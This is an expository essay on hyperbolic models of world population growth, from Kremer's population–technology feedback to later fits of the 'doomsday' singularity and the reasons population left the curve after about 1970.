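The 1960 argument about coalitions against nature did not include a measurable cause. Most later authors attributed the faster growth to technology instead. More people produce more inventions, which let the land feed more people, who then invent more. The economist Michael Kremer derived the simple hyperbola from three such assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

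### From food and invention to N²

The derivation begins with food. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that N people working a fixed area of land produce A × N^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Twice as many workers then produce less than twice as much, so output per person falls as the land fills up. Kremer assumes that population grows when output per person is above a certain level, y, and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where output per person equals y:

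N = (A/y)^(1/(1 − α)).

If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology leads to about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

The Malthusian assumption is that technology limits population. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe the theory's central hypothesis that, before industrialisation, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually produced a larger population that was not significantly richer. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives the example that the Earth has too little edible wild food to support more than 10 million foragers.

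The assumption fails if richer people choose to have fewer children, as they have in recent decades, or if technology improves faster than people can reproduce. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) analyses a version in which population grows toward a rising limit. While the limit rises slowly, population stays close to it and grows hyperbolically. Once the limit rises faster than people can multiply, population falls behind and grows exponentially at its own maximum rate. The infinite population therefore comes from Kremer's simplification that population adjusts to the food supply instantly, not from the feedback alone.

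The next assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Ten times as many people then make ten times as many inventions. All of them can benefit, because an idea is "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A new plough takes the same work to invent whether one village uses it or a whole continent. The assumption fails if inventions do not spread, if inventors duplicate each other's work, or if crowding leaves people too poor to experiment. Kremer considers the last possibility and calculates that, with α at 2/3, extra people would slow technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income.

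Finally, Kremer assumes that each invention improves existing technology by a percentage, so that progress is proportional to the level already reached:

dA/dt = gNA,

where g measures the inventiveness of an average person. Dividing by A gives technology a growth rate of gN. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast, so

(1/N)(dN/dt) = gN/(1 − α), or dN/dt = N²/C, with C = (1 − α)/g.

This is the equation of the simple hyperbola. If C is 179 billion, its 1960 value, and α is 2/3, a population of one billion would improve technology by about 0.19% a year and grow by 0.56% a year.

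Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, explain why the number of people added each year would grow with the square of the population. If population rises from 10 million to 100 million, technology must have become roughly ten times as productive to support it. There are also ten times as many inventors, who improve technology at ten times the percentage rate. Because that rate applies to a level of technology ten times as high, technology advances a hundred times as much each year and can support a hundred times as many additional people.

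The percentage assumption is the easiest of the three to doubt. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that it implies ever faster technological growth as population rises, which did not happen after the Second World War. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount to technology, its percentage effect shrinks as technology advances. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population then rises with N^α, or about N^(2/3), instead of N. Population still follows a general hyperbola, with an exponent k of 1.5, and becomes infinite at a finite date.

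### Taagepera's population and skills

The political scientist Rein Taagepera had published the same idea in 1976, and returned to it in a 1979 paper on people, skills and resources. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, restates the model as two equations:

dN/dt = bA^n N and dA/dt = hN^m A.

Here b, h, n and m are constants, and A covers social organisation as well as tools. Population and skills would each grow exponentially if the other stayed constant, but each raises the other's growth rate. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and, if skills are zero when population is zero, shows that A^n is proportional to N^m. Substituting this into the population equation makes dN/dt proportional to N^(m+1).

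Taagepera's model, unlike Kremer's, does not require population to be at the limit of its food supply. It also allows other exponents, since k = 1/m, where m is 1 if only the number of innovators matters and larger if they also stimulate each other. Taagepera's fit to the years 400 to 1900 gives k = 0.70 and m = 1.43, which suggests that such interaction mattered. But the 1960 fit gave k = 0.99 and m of about 1, so the conclusion depends heavily on which centuries are included.

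Taagepera considers the first equation the weak part of the model because it connects population growth directly to skills, when skills would first have to raise the number of people the Earth can support.

### Kremer's test with rising seas

Kremer first tested the theory on world population estimates for 37 periods, from a million years ago to 1990. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed very close to zero growth at zero population. That slope corresponds to a C of about 191 billion, near the 1960 value. The slope hardly changed when Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, though the share of variation in growth rates that population explained fell from 92% to 62%. Population also predicted growth in three other sets of estimates.

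These results confirm the shape of the curve but provide little evidence about its cause. Kremer's second test examines the cause more directly. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been ahead technologically when Columbus restored contact.

In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology, as the theory predicts. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making. If size made no difference, four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, also fits, because its last inhabitants died out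 roughly 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Adding it reduces the odds to one in 120.

The odds treat every ranking as equally likely before the seas rose, but the Old World differed from the other regions in climate and in the plants and animals available to domesticate, as well as in size. Tasmania is also hard to explain, because its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill, while the basic equations only allow technology to advance. Kremer notes that adding a rate of forgetting could explain such cases.

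Kremer also calculated population densities. He assumed that every region started with the same density in 10,000 BC and chose the feedback constant to match the Old World's density in 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
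| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gives densities of the right order of magnitude for Australia and Tasmania, but less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. To match the Old World, it needs a feedback more than six times as strong as that estimated for the world as a whole. With feedback that strong, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. Kremer calls the assumptions behind this calculation heroic, and suggests that a low estimate of the starting population explains part of the discrepancy. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that population size affects invention, but the densities do not support the exact form of the equation.

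### Population and output up to 1973

Nobody has long-run measurements of technology, so Korotayev and Malkov replaced it with something that economic historians do estimate. Their variable S is the surplus: yearly output per person above the $440, in 1990 international dollars, that they think a population needs just to maintain its size. The model is

dN/dt = aSN and dS/dt = bNS,

where a and b are constants. A larger surplus lowers death rates and speeds up population growth, while more people bring more innovation and so a faster-growing surplus.

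If S is proportional to N, the first equation gives the simple hyperbola. S then also follows a hyperbola, and the total surplus, S × N, is proportional to the square of population. World output should therefore rise in proportion to one over the square of the time remaining. Korotayev and Malkov ran the model year by year from AD 1 to 1973 and compared the results with the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. They report that the model accounts for 99.2% of the variation in population and 99.86% of the variation in output. They limit it to average incomes below about $3,000, because above that level further increases in income no longer went with faster population growth.

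The surplus was not proportional to population over the whole period, since population grew 17-fold between AD 1 and 1973 and the surplus more than 800-fold. The surplus was about $4 in AD 1, with 231 million people. On the curves that Korotayev and Malkov fitted separately to population and output, it was about $3,700 in 1973, with 4 billion people. Their starting values make the surplus proportional to population minus roughly 226 million, so the simulated population hardly grows at first and approaches a hyperbola only later. For a version of the model that adds education, Postnikov (2015) similarly finds in *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model* that population follows a pure hyperbola only if it is in exact balance with the surplus from the start.

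Readers also cannot reproduce the reported fit from the published constants. With the printed value of a, 0.000011383, the two equations become infinite around the year 1600, which rules out a close fit to 1973. With a value about a fifth smaller, this would happen around 2000. The discrepancy does not invalidate the idea of the model.

### Was there one connected population?

All these models treat humanity as a single pool of inventors. Historians can object that people in Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia had no contact with each other for most of the past two thousand years. Korotayev and Malkov accept this but answer that most people lived in a connected zone that began in West Asia around 10,000 BC and eventually stretched from the Atlantic to the Pacific. Cereals, cattle, the plough, the wheel and iron-working spread through it. Tasmania had only about 4,000 inhabitants, too few to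 affect the world total.

The connections did not need to be fast. Taagepera notes that major innovations only had to spread between Eurasia's main population centres in much less time than population took to double. After the year 400, doubling took about a thousand years. This is a good answer for the simple feedback, but Korotayev and Malkov weaken their case by also citing the hyperbola itself as a sign of unity. The connections are supposed to explain the hyperbola, so only the archaeological evidence of spreading inventions counts as independent support.

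Nielsen (2016), in *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, rejects the feedback between population and technology as circular because it explains each by the other. But two quantities can each make the other grow without any circular reasoning, as when a bank balance earns interest and the interest increases the balance. Given the starting values and the constants, the equations determine both population and technology at every later date.

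Nielsen's other, more serious objection is that no one has shown that population was always close to a limit set by technology, and that keeping it there for thousands of years would take an implausible degree of fine-tuning. The Malthusian reply is that population corrects itself. Taagepera points out that a population growing by 2% a year can multiply sixfold in 90 years, so it should not stay far below the limit for long.

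Kremer's figures for Europe fit that reply. Europe's population fell from 79 million in 1300 to 60 million in 1400, after the Black Death, and was back to 81 million by 1500. Growth slowed from 0.30% a year in the fifteenth century to 0.21% in the sixteenth and 0.10% between 1600 and 1650. One would expect such a slowdown in a population returning to a limit, but war also slowed growth after 1600, and a single episode cannot show that the limit applied everywhere.

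### Karev's mixture of groups

Georgy Karev, in *Dynamics of inhomogeneous populations and global demography models*, objects to the equation dN/dt = N²/C itself. The number of possible pairs in a population rises with N², so the equation seems to make growth depend on contacts between everyone on Earth. Karev (2012), in *The HKV method of solving of replicator equations*, concludes that the equation makes no biological sense for large populations. He adds that growth slowed during the decades when most of humanity became connected.

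The objection is strong against theories in which people must interact directly. It is weaker against Kremer's theory, because a farmer can use a plough without meeting its inventor. Kremer gets N² by multiplying the number of inventors by the number of people whom existing technology supports.

Karev also offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on technology or cooperation. Suppose a population consists of groups, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate, which parents pass on to their children. Take one group of 500 people that stays the same size and another of 500 that grows by 2% a year. The average growth rate is 1% at first. After 50 years the second group has 1,359 members, and the average is almost 1.5%. The average rises because the fast-growing group makes up more of the total, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

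With only two groups, the average growth rate can never exceed 2%. To get a hyperbola, Karev needs a continuous range of growth rates with no upper limit, in which higher rates are exponentially rarer. If the average rate starts at 1% a year, the initial size of the group with growth rate r is proportional to e^(−100r). After t years that group has multiplied by e^(rt), so its size is proportional to e^(−(100 − t)r). Adding up all the groups gives a total proportional to 1/(100 − t), a simple hyperbola with its singularity in year 100. A population that starts with 1,000 people develops as follows.

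| Year | Total population | Average growth rate (% a year) | People in groups growing by more than 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 7 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 2 | 164 |
| 75 | 4,000 | 4 | 1,146 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 10 | 6,065 |

The total becomes infinite because the range of growth rates has no upper limit. Karev therefore caps the rate at 11.4% a year, a value chosen to fit the historical record. The curve then stays close to the hyperbola until the late twentieth century, when it becomes exponential instead of reaching infinity. The capped model still gives more than 20 billion people in 2026, so Karev adds a ceiling on total population to match the actual slowdown in growth.

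The mixture is mathematically valid, but it is a doubtful account of two thousand years of history. Karev starts with 100 million people in the year 0 and an average growth rate of 1/2025, or about 0.05% a year. The groups growing by more than 1% a year then contain 0.16 of a person in the year 0, and just over half of the world's population by 1960. Karev recognises this kind of problem in a similar model of dying trees, where some groups begin with less than one tree. The theory also works only if the initial growth rates follow one particular distribution, and it doesn't explain why they should.

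### Telling the explanations apart

The feedback and the uncapped mixture lead to exactly the same formula, so we cannot use population totals to tell them apart. *A Toy Model Mechanism for Greater-Than-Exponential Human Population Growth* obtains accelerating growth in another way, from two populations that help each other reproduce.

Even a wrong curve can fit population data like this very well. Korotayev and Malkov fitted population with a squared hyperbola, the curve they recommend for economic output, and it accounted for 99.63% of the variation, against 99.91% for a simple hyperbola. Any curve that stays low for centuries and then rises steeply will score highly, because the few large recent values account for most of the variation.

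Kremer's and Karev's models differ on what happens if a population splits in two. In Kremer's, each half has half as many inventors and grows at half the rate, so its singularity is twice as far away. In Karev's, each half keeps the same mix of groups and grows as fast as before. Rising seas split populations in much this way, and the ranking of the isolated regions in 1500 fits Kremer's model better.

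The explanations also differ on where the acceleration takes place. If it comes from a changing mix of groups, the fast-growing groups should make up a rising share of the population while each group's growth rate stays the same. Kremer's estimates show little sign of this among large regions. India's growth rate rose from 0.06% a year after 200 BC to 2.2% after 1950, while its share of world population fell from 21% to 18%. Growth also accelerated in China and Europe, and neither came to dominate the total. Karev could reply that the relevant groups are families within each region. Family records could test that. In the uncapped mixture, the standard deviation of growth rates always equals their average, so differences between families should have widened as growth sped up.

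A third possibility is that technology accelerates regardless of population size. Kremer shows that this can also produce a hyperbola, if progress is proportional to about the fourth power of existing technology. But each doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. This is strong evidence against this version, and it could not have come from population figures alone.

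## What dates did later fits of the same curve give?

Later population fits that kept the singularity gave dates from 2026 to 2078, mostly later than the original. The singularity date of a true hyperbola is constant, so refitting the curve with thirty more years of data should give the same date with a smaller margin of error.

### Von Hoerner and the route to the stars

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the radio astronomer von Hoerner (1975) plotted two thousand years of population estimates beside their growth rates. Both had risen about 40-fold and stayed proportional to within 10%. He therefore set k to 1 and needed only one constant, C, which works out at 200 billion. With 3.73 billion people alive in 1972, C/N was 54 years, which put the singularity in 2026.

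He gave no margin of error. If the constant varies by the 10% he allowed for his data, the date ranges from about 2021 to 2032, almost the same range as in the 1960 paper. This agreement adds little support for the date, because he knew that paper and relied on reference works from the same period. He also plotted 1/N for the previous 300 years and saw no sign of levelling off up to 1970.

Von Hoerner estimated that the Earth could feed 180 billion people if farmers irrigated all its land and planted it with wheat. On his curve, the population reaches that limit in 2025, a year before the singularity. It would reach a limit ten times lower only ten years sooner, so the exact limit hardly affects the date when growth is this close to the singularity. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) gives his "doomsday" years as 2020 to 2050,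 which also includes the dates for his limits on living space and on heating the planet.

Von Hoerner's main purpose was to show that emigration to other stars cannot relieve crowding. If a civilisation's population grows by 2% a year, it must enlarge the volume of space it occupies by 2% a year to avoid crowding, which means enlarging the radius by about 0.67%. Once the radius reaches 150 light years, the frontier must advance one light year per year, and it can't move any faster even with ships that travel at almost the speed of light. Von Hoerner counted 30,000 habitable planets within that radius and calculated that the population would fill them in about 500 years.

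The count is too high because he used the volume of the sphere, about 500,000 cubic parsecs, as the number of stars, without multiplying it by his density of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec. His own figures give roughly 1,900 habitable planets and a delay of about 380 years, which strengthens his conclusion.

Von Hoerner switched from his hyperbola to steady 2% growth for this calculation, so his case against emigration doesn't depend on the date 2026. On the hyperbola, the population would reach 30,000 times its 1972 level about 16 hours before the singularity, too soon for any ship to have reached a destination.

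### Carter's later date

Carter (2011), the astrophysicist behind the probabilistic doomsday argument, fitted a simple hyperbola to United Nations figures up to about 2000. He obtained C = 240 billion and a date of about 2040, but gave no margin of error. In *Hominid evolution*, he reports noticing the pattern before learning that von Foerster and von Hoerner had published it.

Newer data account for the delay. The world's population in late 1999 was about 6 billion. The 1960 formula gives 6.8 billion for that date, and Carter's curve gives 5.96 billion. Carter says the new constants also fit medieval times better, but this depends on which population estimates are used. For the year 1000, Carter's curve gives 231 million people, which is further from the Mathematical Association of America's estimate than the 1960 formula's figure is.

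Carter also tries to explain the size of C, which the other fits only estimate from data. Multiplying a human generation of about 20 years by the roughly 10 billion bits of information in the genome gives 200 billion. Carter argues that C fell as larger brains made our ancestors more inventive. But useful mutations are rare in a small population, which limits how fast genes can improve. Once new techniques spread faster than that limit, brains stopped growing and C stopped changing. The argument is accurate only to an order of magnitude, so it can't help choose between 2026 and 2040. It also holds only if C has stayed roughly constant since our species appeared.

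### The trade-off between date and exponent

Von Hoerner and Carter could get a single date because they fixed the exponent k at 1. Johansen and Sornette tried to fit the date and the exponent together and found the problem "highly degenerate", meaning that many different pairs of values fit the data almost equally well.

This follows from the general hyperbola, in which population multiplies by (s1/s2)^k between two dates with s1 and s2 years remaining before the singularity. A later singularity adds the same number of years to s1 and s2, which brings their ratio closer to 1, so k must be larger to produce the same growth. Johansen and Sornette date a population of one billion to 1804 and six billion to 1999. If the singularity falls in 2030, the time remaining shrinks from 226 years to 31, a factor of 7.3, and k must be 0.90 to give sixfold growth. If it falls in 2050, the factor is only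 4.8 and k must be 1.14. The table compares three curves through both points with Johansen and Sornette's other population figures.

| Year | Population (billions) | 2030, k = 0.90 | 2040, k = 1.02 | 2050, k = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1600 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1927 | 2.0 | 2.03 | 2.13 | 2.20 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.81 |
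| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.47 | 4.61 | 4.72 |

Moving the date by 20 years changes the twentieth-century figures by less than 10%. The latest date gives the best fit for 1974 and 1987 and the worst for the early centuries. Johansen and Sornette found the same pattern when they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn.

Yakovenko quotes Johansen and Sornette's exponents for these three dates as 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, but their paper reports those numbers for a world stock-market index, with the date fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060. The mistake matters little because the population figures above give nearly the same exponents. Yakovenko argues that exponents so close to 1 are consistent with a simple hyperbola. If k is exactly 1, the populations of 1804 and 1999 put the singularity in 2038, but the date is this precise only because k is assumed to be 1.

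### A date that kept its distance

With the date and exponent both free to vary, Johansen and Sornette's basic fit gives a date of 2078 and an exponent of about 1.9. As printed, its constants imply only about 11 million people in the year 0, instead of 300 million. This mismatch has little effect on the fit because errors are measured in numbers of people, so missing almost everyone in the year 0 counts no more than missing the 1999 total by 5%.

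Instead of adopting 2078, Johansen and Sornette added waves to the curve, so that population swings above and below the hyperbola and each wave is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. Such waves appear in other systems approaching a breakdown, including materials about to fracture. Adding them cut the typical error by about three quarters and moved the date to 2056. Johansen and Sornette then tested the result by leaving out data from either end. Leaving out up to three of the earliest points never moved the date by more than three years, but the latest points affected it much more.

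| Last year of data | Fitted date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Their preferred date, 2052 ± 10, covers seven of their eight fits, which give dates from 2043 to 2062. They set aside the other, whose data end in 1970, as discrepant. The margin is therefore the spread of results from overlapping data and does not allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

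The last column is a bad sign for the formula, because the time remaining should have fallen by 29 years between 1970 and 1999 but fell by only two. The growth rate had been declining since the 1960s, and the main effect on the fit was a later date for the singularity. Someone who refitted the curve every ten years would have kept finding a singularity about 60 years away.

The waves are not well established either. Their formula has seven adjustable constants, and the longest series has only 19 data points. Johansen and Sornette don't count three of the constants as free, because they calculate them from the other four by solving linear equations. But those three are still fitted to the data, so they make a close fit easier even if the waves aren't real.

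### World output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette looked for support in estimates of world economic output since the year 0 and in six stock-market indices, fitting the hyperbola to the logarithm of each value. This implies much more explosive growth than a hyperbola in the value itself, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises only in a straight line. They fixed the date of the singularity at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found that each fitted the data reasonably well.

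Only the two longest stock series gave reliable results when the date was allowed to vary. The Dow Jones index, extended back to 1790, gave 2068, and the Standard & Poor's index, from 1871, gave 2067. The dates are a year apart, but the exponents differ widely, at 0.27 and 1.3 respectively. Adding waves to the curve moved the Dow Jones date to 2053, close to the 2056 found for population.

Johansen and Sornette consider this agreement remarkable and attribute it to people, capital and technology reinforcing each other's growth. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because two other solutions for the Dow Jones give dates of 2046 and 2067, with typical errors less than 0.3% larger than that of the best one. They had also rejected most of their candidate fits because the constants fell outside the ranges they expected from earlier work on stock-market crashes. The six indices are not independent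 evidence, since the European companies in one are also included in the broader international ones.

### One hyperbola or two?

All the population fits so far use one curve for the whole record. Yakovenko went back to 10,000 BCE and found that one curve was not enough. Up to about 1700 the estimates follow

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T is 2,800 years and C is 1,090 billion. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE there were too few people for the second, hyperbolic term to matter much, so population grew by about 0.036% a year and doubled roughly every 1,900 years. The second term gradually became more important, and matched the first when the curve reached 390 million people in 1191. This curve becomes infinite in the year 3130.

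Population then rose above that curve. Yakovenko dates the change to 1693 and fits the later centuries with the same equation, but with T = 593 years, C = 263 billion and a singularity in 2030. At the 1693 population of 580 million, the earlier constants imply growth of 0.09% a year and the later ones 0.39%. Had the earlier growth continued, world population today would be about 0.8 billion.

This contradicts the 1960 claim that one law had held for a hundred generations. At 20 years per generation, the population had followed the faster curve for only about 15 generations before 2000. On Yakovenko's account, even a perfect population record up to the time of Elizabeth I would have given a date of 3130, about 1,100 years too late. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that she could have predicted the date to within 110 years.

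Whether the break is real depends largely on how many people were alive in Roman times. The 1960 formula gives 95 million for the year 1, and von Hoerner's 40-fold increase implies nearly the same number. Yakovenko's curve gives 190 million, and Johansen and Sornette's figure is higher still. Starting from 95 million, population had to grow about fivefold by 1650 to stay on the 1960 hyperbola. On Yakovenko's curve it grows only threefold, so more of the growth comes later and the line bends. Carter considers the ancient estimates too uncertain to distinguish between such fits, but the higher figures in more recent work favour a break. Yakovenko's data come from a single historical database until 1799, so the break does not result from splicing different sources together.

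A break is also a problem for theories of the constant C. In Kremer's model, C depends on how inventive an average person is and how hard it is to feed more people from the same land, so at least one of these must have changed sharply around 1700. Carter derives C from the human genome, which did not change then, although an order-of-magnitude argument allows for a factor of four. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, because population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. This is good evidence that the two were linked, but it doesn't show what started the faster growth. Half of the rise in carbon dioxide between 1700 and 2023 came after 1987.

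Yakovenko's date of 2030 depends on an assumption about how growth slows down, as well as on a fit to the years 1700–2000. The curve that reaches infinity in 2030 gives about 8.2 billion people in 1999, over a third too many. Yakovenko chose its constants together with those of a finite curve that falls below it and peaks in 2030. Dates of 2040 and 2050 also gave decent fits up to 2000, but the finite curve could not then match the later figures.

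The table compares these fits with the 1960 original. C is in billions of people multiplied by years, and A and B are also fitted constants.

| Fit | Data | Formula | Main constants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1–1958 | N = C/s^k | C = 179, k = 0.99 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Von Hoerner | Population, about 2,000 years to 1972 | N = C/s | C = 200 | 2026 |
| Carter | Population, to about 2000 | N = C/s | C = 240 | 2040 |
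| Johansen and Sornette, basic | Population, 0–1999 | N = A + B/s^k | k = 1.9 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population, 0–1999 | The same, plus waves | k = 1.35 ± 0.11 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Johansen and Sornette, Dow Jones | Share prices, 1790–1999 | log of index = A + B/s^k | k = 0.27 | 2068 (2053 with waves) |
| Johansen and Sornette, Standard & Poor's | Share prices, 1871–1999 | log of index = A + B/s^k | k = 1.3 | 2067 |
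| Yakovenko, earlier curve | Population, 10,000 BCE–1700 | N = (C/T)/(e^(s/T) − 1) | C = 1,090, T = 2,800 years | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later curve | Population, from 1700 | N = (C/T)/(e^(s/T) − 1) | C = 263, T = 593 years | 2030 |

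## When and why did world population leave the curve?

Later fits of the hyperbola mostly gave later dates for the singularity because population growth had begun to slow. Sources disagree about when population left the 1960 curve. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) dates the turn to 1962. According to Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), population followed the equation through 1973. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to around 2000.

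Most of this disagreement is about what counts as leaving the curve. For almost twenty years, world population was larger than the curve predicted but was growing more slowly than the curve.

### The formula and the population figures

The table compares the 1960 formula's values with current estimates from the United Nations (2024), both for 1 July of each year.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Population relative to the formula |
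|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.45 | 2.49 | +2% |
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | +7% |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | +12% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | +11% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | +4% |
| 1995 | 5.91 | 5.76 | −2% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | −12% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | −38% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | −72% |

World population stayed above the curve for about 33 years after the article appeared. The gap peaked at about 12% in the mid-1970s and closed around the end of 1993, when both figures were close to 5.6 billion. This agrees with MacEachern's date.

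Small choices in the calculation move the crossing by a year or two. The mathematician Brad Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By current estimates, it was about 1% below the curve by the middle of that year. But putting the whole number 1994 into the formula gives the value for 1 January, which is slightly below the July population. Popular versions of the equation often round k from 0.99 to 1, which lowers the curve by about 3% in the 1990s and delays the crossing until the start of 1996.

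Von Foerster and his co-authors would not have worried about a departure of 1% or 2%, because their formula missed their own data by about 7% on average. World population first fell more than 7% below the curve in 1998. Before then, population totals alone gave little reason to reject the curve, so around 2000 is a reasonable date for the departure by this test.

The crossing also came late because the fitted curve was already too low in 1960. If the curve is raised by 7% to match that year's population, with the same singularity date, population falls below it in 1987.

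### Slower growth, larger numbers

Growth rates show the change much earlier. On the 1960 curve, the growth rate is 0.99/s, where s is the time remaining, so it rises as s shrinks. The table gives five-year averages calculated from the formula and the UN's population estimates.

| Period | Growth rate on the curve (% a year) | Actual growth rate (% a year) | People added a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
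| 1960–65 | 1.55 | 2.01 | 64 |
| 1965–70 | 1.68 | 2.05 | 72 |
| 1970–75 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 75 |
| 1975–80 | 2.03 | 1.77 | 75 |
| 1980–85 | 2.26 | 1.81 | 84 |
| 1985–90 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 92 |
| 1990–95 | 2.93 | 1.56 | 86 |
| 1995–2000 | 3.44 | 1.38 | 83 |

The actual growth rate fell below the curve's around 1975, when population was still 12% above the curve. The gap then shrank until the curve overtook actual population 18 years later.

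The underlying law failed slightly earlier still, in the early 1970s, close to the date in Futility Closet. It bases the growth rate on the actual population, which was larger than the curve predicted. For the 3.69 billion people alive in 1970, the law gives growth of about 2.0% a year, which matches the actual rate. For the 4.07 billion alive in 1975, it gives 2.2%, but actual growth was about 1.9%.

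World population grew fastest in 1962 and 1963, at a rate well above the 1.5% or so that the curve required. A surge of births in China after the famine of 1959–61 helped raise the rate. But a hyperbola needs a growth rate that keeps rising, so the peak was the earliest sign that population would leave the curve, even though it kept growing faster than the curve for another twelve years.

The slowdown was hard to notice because the number of people added each year kept rising until the late 1980s, as the falling growth rate applied to a larger population. The world added between 83 and 92 million people a year in each five-year period from 1980 to 2000, and about 86 million a year over the next two decades. Population has therefore grown almost in a straight line since 1980, whereas on a simple hyperbola the yearly addition quadruples whenever population doubles.

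### Two checks in *Science*

*Science* published two checks of the forecast while population was still ahead of it. The mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in July 1975, and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared in September 1987.

Current figures support that title. Population was near its greatest lead over the curve in mid-1975, when Serrin wrote, and was still about 7% ahead in 1987. Measured in years, however, most of the lead disappeared between 1974 and 1987. The formula reaches four billion people in the spring of 1980, about six years after the world did. It reaches five billion in the autumn of 1989, only about two years after July 1987, when the United Nations marked the birth of the five-billionth person.

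In "The Scientific Revolution in Demography" (1990), Umpleby compared the dispute over the doomsday equation to the upheavals that the historian Thomas Kuhn had described in other sciences, when a new theory displaces an established one. In his account, demographers assumed that population would become stable, while natural scientists observed instability. World population grew by about 1.7% in 1990, while the curve required 2.7%, and it fell behind the curve less than four years later.

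Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *יום הדין שלא הגיע* ("The Doomsday That Never Came"), writes that for decades the equation predicted the future better than most demographers. This may be true of the 1960s and 1970s, when growth surprised many forecasters, but it is wrong for the end of the century. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was 2% too high. The 1960 formula's figure for the same year was 14% too high.

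### Why falling death rates were not enough

Population growth sped up after 1945 mainly because death rates fell. In the demographic transition, death rates usually fall first, and the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. Around 1950 the world had about 37 births and 20 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so the population grew by about 1.7% a year. Vaccines, antibiotics, mosquito control and better food supplies then lowered the death rate further while the birth rate stayed high, and annual growth passed 2%.

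Falling death rates could speed up growth only so far. If births had stayed at 37 per 1,000 and deaths had fallen to 7, population would have grown by 3% a year, but the 1960 curve requires faster growth than that from late 1993. If nobody had died at all, growth would have been 3.7%, which the curve passes at the start of 2000. After that, population could have stayed on the curve only if women had more children than in 1950 and that number kept rising.

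Very high birth rates are possible for a while. Among the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, women who married young had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century, and the community grew by roughly 4% a year. The curve's annual growth rate passes 4% in 2002 and reaches 15% in 2020, which is faster than any human population could reproduce.

World population growth stopped accelerating and began to slow because women had fewer children. The total fertility rate fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1960s to 3.7 in 1980, 3.3 in 1990 and about 2.2 now. The population is still growing, with about 16 births and 8 deaths a year for every 1,000 people.

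### Which part of the feedback failed?

The link between output and population growth in Kremer's feedback failed. Farmers kept raising production faster than population grew. The food supply rose from about 2,200 kilocalories per person a day in 1961 to more than 2,900 in recent years, even as population more than doubled.

Prosperity kept lowering death rates, and life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 now. But prosperity no longer brought more births, and couples in richer countries generally had fewer children than those in poorer ones.

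Economists and demographers disagree about how much each part of development contributed to smaller families. Better child survival is an obvious candidate. In 1950, more than a fifth of the world's children died before age five, compared with less than 4% today. Parents who want four surviving children need five births if a fifth of children die, but only slightly more than four if 4% die.

That change reduces births without slowing population growth, since the family still raises four children. Growth slows only if parents come to want fewer surviving children. Lower mortality may encourage this by making it less risky to spend heavily on educating one or two. But lower mortality is not always necessary, since births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when many children still died young.

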